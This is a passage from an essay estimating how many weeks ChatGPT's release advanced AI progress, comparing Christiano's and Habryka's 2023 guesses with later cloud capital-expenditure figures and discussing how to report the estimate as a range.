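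The length of the delay is the other large uncertainty, and an estimate that uses a single delay leaves it out. The earlier example allowed a 20% chance that the surge would otherwise have come two years late, which would give a lead of almost nine months after four years. Including that chance makes the expected lead about 12 weeks, twice the most likely lead, and about 60% of it comes from the two-year case. Habryka's "long tail" of race effects raised his estimate in the same way, so he and Christiano could disagree partly because one was thinking of an average and the other of a typical case.

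### What the 2023 guesses missed

Both men discussed ChatGPT's effect as a percentage of one year's investment. Investment then grew rapidly for several years, so even a short delay shifts a large amount of money. If ChatGPT raised the four largest cloud companies' capital expenditure by 9.5% in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, it added about $120 billion, twelve times Habryka's $10 billion. The companies also kept raising their forecasts. Early in 2026, Platformonomics put the four companies' combined forecasts for the year at about $645 billion, and by October they had reached $720 to $740 billion.

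The estimates in weeks have held up much better than the estimate in dollars, because they depend on the percentage increase in inputs, and the total was larger too. The calculation gives a 9.5% increase, compared with the 2 to 5% that Christiano and Habryka had agreed on. It gives a speedup of six weeks after four years, which is between Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks and Habryka's of 8 to 16.

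However, their ranges are for when AGI arrives, and the lead keeps growing until then. If AGI comes ten years after ChatGPT, the lead in the first case is almost nine weeks, within Habryka's range. If inputs on the counterfactual path instead grow as fast as computing power, the lead is about five weeks, just above Christiano's range. Neither named a date for AGI or a growth rate for investment, although Christiano said his answer depended partly on investment growth.

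Habryka's total for 2023 was also too high for this estimate. A commenter in the thread calculated that if four technology companies each invested $50 billion, paid salaries of $300,000 and spent twice as much on capital as on pay, each would need about 55,000 people. The companies employed 100,000 to 200,000 people each in total, and the commenter guessed that the major companies' combined investment was $50 billion. The four companies' capital expenditure in 2023 was $155 billion, including Amazon's warehouses, and buyers worldwide spent an estimated $39 billion on AI chips.

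Habryka's $10 billion is a larger share of a smaller total. It would be about a quarter of the spending on chips, though much of it would have paid for people. The commenter was right, however, that large companies cannot put so much new money to use within a year. The four companies' total fell in 2023 and did not show the extra money that Habryka expected.

Neither side said much about the delay between ordering chips and using them. If the delay is the same in both worlds, it shifts every result later by that amount. With a one-year delay, the lead in November 2026 is about five weeks, the figure calculated for three years without a delay.

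### Reporting the estimate as a range

A range needs a date, a counterfactual and a list of what it leaves out. For the calculation here, a fair statement would be:

By November 2026, ChatGPT had put AI progress about six weeks ahead of where it would otherwise have been, with a plausible range of 1 to 20 weeks. This estimate assumes that another release within about a year would have caused a surge of the same size.

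The lower end of the range assumes the surge was a one-time jump in computing power, and the upper end assumes a delay of 371 days. The range comes from changing assumptions one at a time, and nobody knows how likely each assumption is, so its ends are not statistical confidence limits. Combining unfavourable assumptions widens the range. If the surge had come a year later and been 10% smaller, the lead would be about six months. With a steep baseline of 32% a year, the 31% growth from 2021 to 2025 leaves no surge to explain, so there is no lead.

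The 16-month estimate assumes that nothing would have replaced ChatGPT, so it should be reported alongside the range, with its own probability. Averaging it with the range makes the result look like an ordinary estimate with a wide margin, but the two figures rest on different assumptions about 2023. A report that does give an average should also give the most likely value. With a 20% chance of a two-year delay, the average is 12 weeks and the most likely value is six weeks.

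The data support an estimate of "about six weeks" but not one as precise as 41.8 days, because the delay alone is too uncertain. The long-run value of 2.2 months holds only if inputs grow at 65% a year indefinitely in both worlds.
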